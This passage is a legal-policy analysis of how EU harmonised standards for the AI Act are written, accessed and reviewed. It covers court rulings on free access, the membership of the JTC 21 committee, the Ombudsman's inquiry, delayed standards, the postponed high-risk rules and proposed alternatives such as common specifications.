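In *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards that were on sale but not freely available. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including copyright, and in 2021 the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. Gornet and Maxwell report that the Court of Justice reasoned that people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law, so the public interest in disclosure outweighed the commercial interest in charging for access.

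Treating standards as "part of EU law" has thus had two practical consequences. A national court can ask the Court of Justice what a standard means, and the answer binds other courts that face the same question. People are also entitled to see the text, which gives Ebers part of what he wanted. He had proposed free access for non-commercial purposes, but he also wanted access to related documents. The European Commission maintains that the ruling covers only standards it has already cited. It argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the public has no comparable claim to them. If that is right, people gain the right to read an AI standard only after it is too late to influence it, although CEN and CENELEC do hold a public enquiry on a finished draft.

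The judgment left unclear whether the EU must now publish standards in full or only release them on request, and whether copyright in them survives (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The answers could affect the standards organisations' income. *Is it really all about the money*, an article on the ruling, notes that they finance their work partly through sales.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this on 21 April 2026. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to measure cigarette emissions by a method other than the ISO one that an EU directive prescribes. It argued that the ISO method took too little account of smokers blocking part of the filter, and that the EU had never published the ISO standards in the Official Journal. In *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), the Court held that access to such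 standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), adds that the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it did not affect copyright.

The foundation still lost on the point that mattered most to it, because it had seen the standards and so could not use their non-publication as a reason to apply another method. A directive made these standards compulsory, so the case does not apply directly to harmonised standards, but it does show that a right to read a standard does not include a right to a better one.

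ISO and IEC are contesting free access to their own texts. They sued the Commission in the General Court in December 2024, arguing among other things that it failed to consult them and did not assess whether an overriding public interest applies to international standards as opposed to harmonised ones (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The outcome matters for AI because, by Gornet and Maxwell's figures, almost a third of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC.

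None of these judgments settled whether a court can declare a harmonised standard invalid, or how closely it would examine one. In *James Elliott* the Court interpreted a standard, and in *Public.Resource.Org* it ruled on access to some standards. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, took *James Elliott* as a sign that the Court would become more active in assessing the legality of standards. The inference is reasonable, since national courts can ask the Court about the validity of EU acts as well as their meaning.

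In *Public.Resource.Org*, Advocate General Medina argued in a non-binding opinion to the Court that the Commission adopts harmonised standards and the standards bodies merely prepare them. If the Court took that view, it could review a standard like any other Commission act. The concern that the EU has unlawfully delegated power to private bodies would also weaken, because the Commission would be the rulemaker. But the Commission would then have to answer in court for technical content that it says it has no power to interfere with.

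This case law strengthens Ebers's claim that standards bodies exercise rulemaking power, although the Court gives the Commission a larger share in the rulemaking than he did. His phrase "in essence immune from judicial review" now looks too confident. He may well prove right that only the Commission's decision to cite a standard is open to challenge. But the Court of Justice has described the Commission's monitoring as detailed, and the Commission says it checks substance. A judge could ask whether it did, so a court is now less likely to stop at formalities. Once the Commission cites a dataset standard, a rejected job applicant should be able to read it without paying. But no court has yet said how far it can examine what a standard requires, and she would have to persuade one to decide that.

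## Who writes the AI standards, what they have delivered and which remedies were adopted

The public may soon be able to read AI standards but cannot look up who wrote them. National standards bodies appoint most of the experts on JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards, and the committee does not publish the experts' employers.

### Who sits on the committee

In a question that the European Commission (2025) answered that January, Corporate Europe Observatory said it had identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% (about 23 people) from academia and 9% (about 13) from civil society.

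In March 2025 the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire about experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The questionnaire result reported by the European Commission is very different, with civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together making up more than half of the experts.

Taken literally, the two results conflict, because if companies and consultancies hold more than half the places, everyone else combined must hold less than half. But the difference in categories alone could explain the gap. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with companies, whereas the Commission's summary puts "independents" on the other side. A self-employed consultant who advises a cloud provider might fit either description. Suppose 76 of the 143 participants worked for companies or consultancies, and 15 of those 76 were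 self-employed. Counting the 15 as independents would leave 61 people on the corporate side and 82 on the other, a majority of 57%.

The data also differ. Corporate Europe Observatory identified the committee's participants from the outside and could have missed some. The questionnaire relied on experts' reports about themselves, and those who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer.

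Outsiders cannot settle the matter. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but no other affiliation, and the questionnaire results posted there are behind a login. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC forbids them to reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, without those people's consent. The Commission has no official statistics. It would help most if consultants had to name their clients, as Corporate Europe Observatory demands, because the dispute may come down to how consultants are classified. Until they name them, neither claimed majority deserves much weight.

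More is known about the four funded stakeholder organisations, all of which follow JTC 21's work. The amounts below are the annual averages that the European Commission gives for all their work on standards, not just AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU funding a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
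| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | Appears to monitor the work without joining technical discussions | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; takes part in several working groups | €366,000 |

These roles are larger than Ebers's account of interest groups suggests. SBS runs the group that drafts some of the most important standards for the Act. But many small firms sell AI systems, and on the cost of compliance they may have more in common with large providers than with the people those systems assess. ETUC receives the least money, though employers' software will rank or monitor many of its members.

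The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system found that EU grants cover most of what the four organisations spend on taking part, but that the organisations still face the practical obstacles Ebers described. The Commission says that StandICT.eu, an EU initiative, has also paid more than €7 million to over 900 individual European experts in information technology standards, and that its next call will focus on AI. That is roughly €8,000 each, which would pay for a good deal of travel but not for a full-time post.

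### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect several sets of documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

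The Commission had by then given two different reasons for keeping the committee's papers from the public. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the minutes. In August it answered a formal request for affiliations and for one working group's minutes by saying it did not hold them. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that five officials from the AI Office unit can open JTC 21's folders on the platform, which complicates the second reason.

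The Commission's position may be correct in law, because EU rules on access to documents cover documents an institution holds. Corporate Europe Observatory also did not use its right to request a review of the refusal. But the result is awkward, because officials can consult the committee's files to supervise it, while a member of the public has to ask two private bodies under whose rules working documents should stay inside the system.

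On 30 April 2026 Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote to the Commission's president again (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and tried to make it inclusive, but she still saw a problem with transparency. The Commission had argued that the Court's ruling on free access gave no right to drafts or minutes. Anjinho read the ruling as leaving the question open, because the Court had considered only finished standards. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss how the Commission would handle requests for such documents and whether it had legal means to require more openness from CEN and CENELEC.

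European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three reasons. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it subjected standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them, and it was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to promote more transparent procedures at the standards bodies, and suggested several ways to do so.

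The European Ombudsman publicly announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The headline sounds firmer than the decision, which asks the Commission to encourage CEN and CENELEC to be more transparent. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so CEN and CENELEC can continue to withhold the names.

The finding on substantive review carries some weight because Anjinho's office inspected documents from the Commission and the standards bodies rather than relying on the Commission's account. But the office was assessing whether the Commission had administered the system properly, which an institution can do even when the system leaves political choices to a private committee.

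### Late standards and a postponed law

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the Act. It based the request on the technical areas in its own proposal, so the standards committee began writing detailed rules for a law that Parliament and the member states were still changing. In 2025, the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final text.

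CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission says it urged them to deal with the problems inside JTC 21, but it does not say that it proposed the measures they chose.

CEN and CENELEC announced those measures in October 2025. A European standard normally goes through two rounds of approval. The first is a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body and the national bodies vote on the draft. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies hold a Formal Vote on it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that, besides handing the delayed drafts to a small group, CEN and CENELEC decided they could publish AI standards straight after a positive enquiry vote, without a Formal Vote.

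Skipping the Formal Vote saves months, but it removes national bodies' chance to reject what the drafters have done with their comments. Suppose a consumer group persuades its national body to object to a weak rule on missing data. If the drafters ignore the objection, the national body no longer has a second vote to hold up the standard. The change therefore weakens the consensus on which Hallensleben based his defence. It also weakens the position of groups without a vote, whose best way of stopping a text was to persuade a national body.

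In October 2026 the Commission cited its first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, on quality management systems. It had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and asked for a new standard focused on compliance with the Act. If the firm selling CV-screening software follows EN 18286, its internal procedures are now presumed to satisfy Article 17, as far as the standard covers that article. No cited standard yet covers whether the firm's training data are representative. The committee was still working on the questions that most worried Ebers nearly three and a half years after the first request.

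Meanwhile the EU had delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Most were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices from August 2027. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, partly because the standards were missing. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the first date to December 2027, giving the CV-screening firm another 16 months, and the second to August 2028.

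Accounts of the regulation give different dates for its adoption because both Parliament and the Council had to approve it. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council completed the approval on 29 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's vote the same day. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, nine days before the original rules would have started to apply.

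The standards are voluntary in law, so each firm could have worked out its own way of meeting the requirements by August 2026. Parliament and the Council nonetheless postponed the binding duties, partly because private bodies had not finished the standards. National authorities were also behind with their preparations, so the standards bodies were not the only cause of the delay. But a job applicant will wait longer for the law's protection partly because a committee she has no say in ran late. Ebers did not discuss this form of influence in his summary.

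The delay is also relevant to the argument that standards are quicker than legislation. Parliament and the Council agreed the postponement in a little over seven months. The comparison is rough, because changing dates is far easier than specifying how to test a dataset, but it shows that the legislature can amend the AI Act quickly when it sees a reason to.

### What became of Ebers's remedies

Ebers's main recommendation was to settle the fundamental choices in legislation. The final Act does this in a few places. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, which gives "bias" a legal reference point that the proposed Act lacked. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a supervising authority,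 filling a gap that Ebers and colleagues had criticised.

But the central requirements on transparency and accuracy stayed as open as in the proposal. The Act does not choose between group and individual fairness, and it sets no threshold above which a provider of hiring software would have to justify a difference in selection rates. Lawmakers gave rejected applicants stronger rights but left standards drafters much the same decisions as before. They also kept self-assessment for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, although Ebers and colleagues had urged them to explore more independent checks.

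Ebers's proposals for a fairer process were only partly adopted. Under Article 40, the Commission must consult an advisory forum of industry, civil society and academia when preparing a standardisation request, and participants in standardisation must seek a balanced representation of interests. These provisions come closest to the access to advisory groups that Ebers wanted. The Act did not give stakeholder organisations a vote on standards or a right to appeal against them. The 2022 amendment, which reserved key decisions for national standards bodies, did not give stakeholder organisations a vote either. The Court of Justice granted free access to finished standards. The only progress on access to related documents has been the Ombudsman's suggestions.

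In October 2026 the Commission proposed a broader reform, a new Regulation on European Standardisation that would repeal the 2012 regulation governing the whole system. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, an organisation that promotes open technology. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the changes would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation. Neither aim responds directly to Ebers. Experience with JTC 21 suggests that speed can come at the expense of consensus, and of the four funded organisations, the one for small firms already has the most money and leads a working group. Parliament and the Council can still amend the proposal, and could consider votes and appeals for the other three.

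### Alternatives to leaving the choice with the committee

Other critics have made different suggestions about where the hard choices should be made. Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz made proposals similar to Ebers's in his 2023 report for the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC. He wanted to keep decisions about fundamental rights out of harmonised standards and to give consumer organisations a stronger position in the remaining work on standards.

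Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different remedy in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). They argued that standards should prescribe minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use of a system can decide what is acceptable. They rejected two other options. Standards bodies could answer ethical questions themselves, but they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. The bodies could also write down existing consensus, but this would leave the unresolved questions to AI developers and users while giving the public a false sense of safety.

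For hiring software, such a standard might oblige the firm to publish selection rates for men and women, and the error rate among qualified applicants in each group. An employer and its works council could then decide whether to use the program. This would prevent the firm from reporting only the measure that makes it look best, a danger Gornet and Maxwell had identified. The committee would still choose the measures, but that is a smaller power than deciding which result is fair. The weakness is that applicants do not sit on a works council, and an employer that likes the software may see little reason to reject it, however good the information.

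The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, agrees that the Act "effectively delegates political decisions" to standards bodies. It expects JTC 21 to produce standards mainly about procedures and documents, and suggests that a benchmarking institute could take on the questions the committee avoids or answers poorly. Article 15 of the final Act contains a modest version of this idea, requiring the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. An institute could measure how often a program overlooks qualified women, but it would need a mandate to set the acceptable rate, just as JTC 21 does.

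That leaves common specifications, the one alternative already in the Act that carries a presumption of conformity. The final Article 41 is narrower than the draft Ebers read in 2021. The Commission may write common specifications only after it has requested a standard and the request has failed: no standards body accepted it, the standards came late, they dealt inadequately with fundamental rights, or they did not match the request. Even then, the Commission must wait if it can expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. The missed deadlines of 2025 probably count as a failed request. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission preferred to consider issuing guidance, which would help providers but carry no presumption of conformity.

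Common specifications would address Ebers's complaint about the courts. They are acts of the Commission, so a national judge who doubted that one was valid could ask the Court of Justice to decide, without first having to establish whose act it was. Anyone, including the rejected job applicant, could also read them in the Official Journal.

Common specifications would do much less for Parliament, which can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers but cannot block the measure. The Commission would consult interest groups through the advisory forum, but they would have no vote either. If the Commission used a common specification to choose between group and individual fairness, national officials who answer to elected ministers would vote on the draft, which is an improvement on JTC 21. But most of the power would have moved from a private committee to the Commission, and the public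 debate that Ebers called for would still not have taken place. The improvement might also be temporary, because the Commission must repeal a common specification once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.
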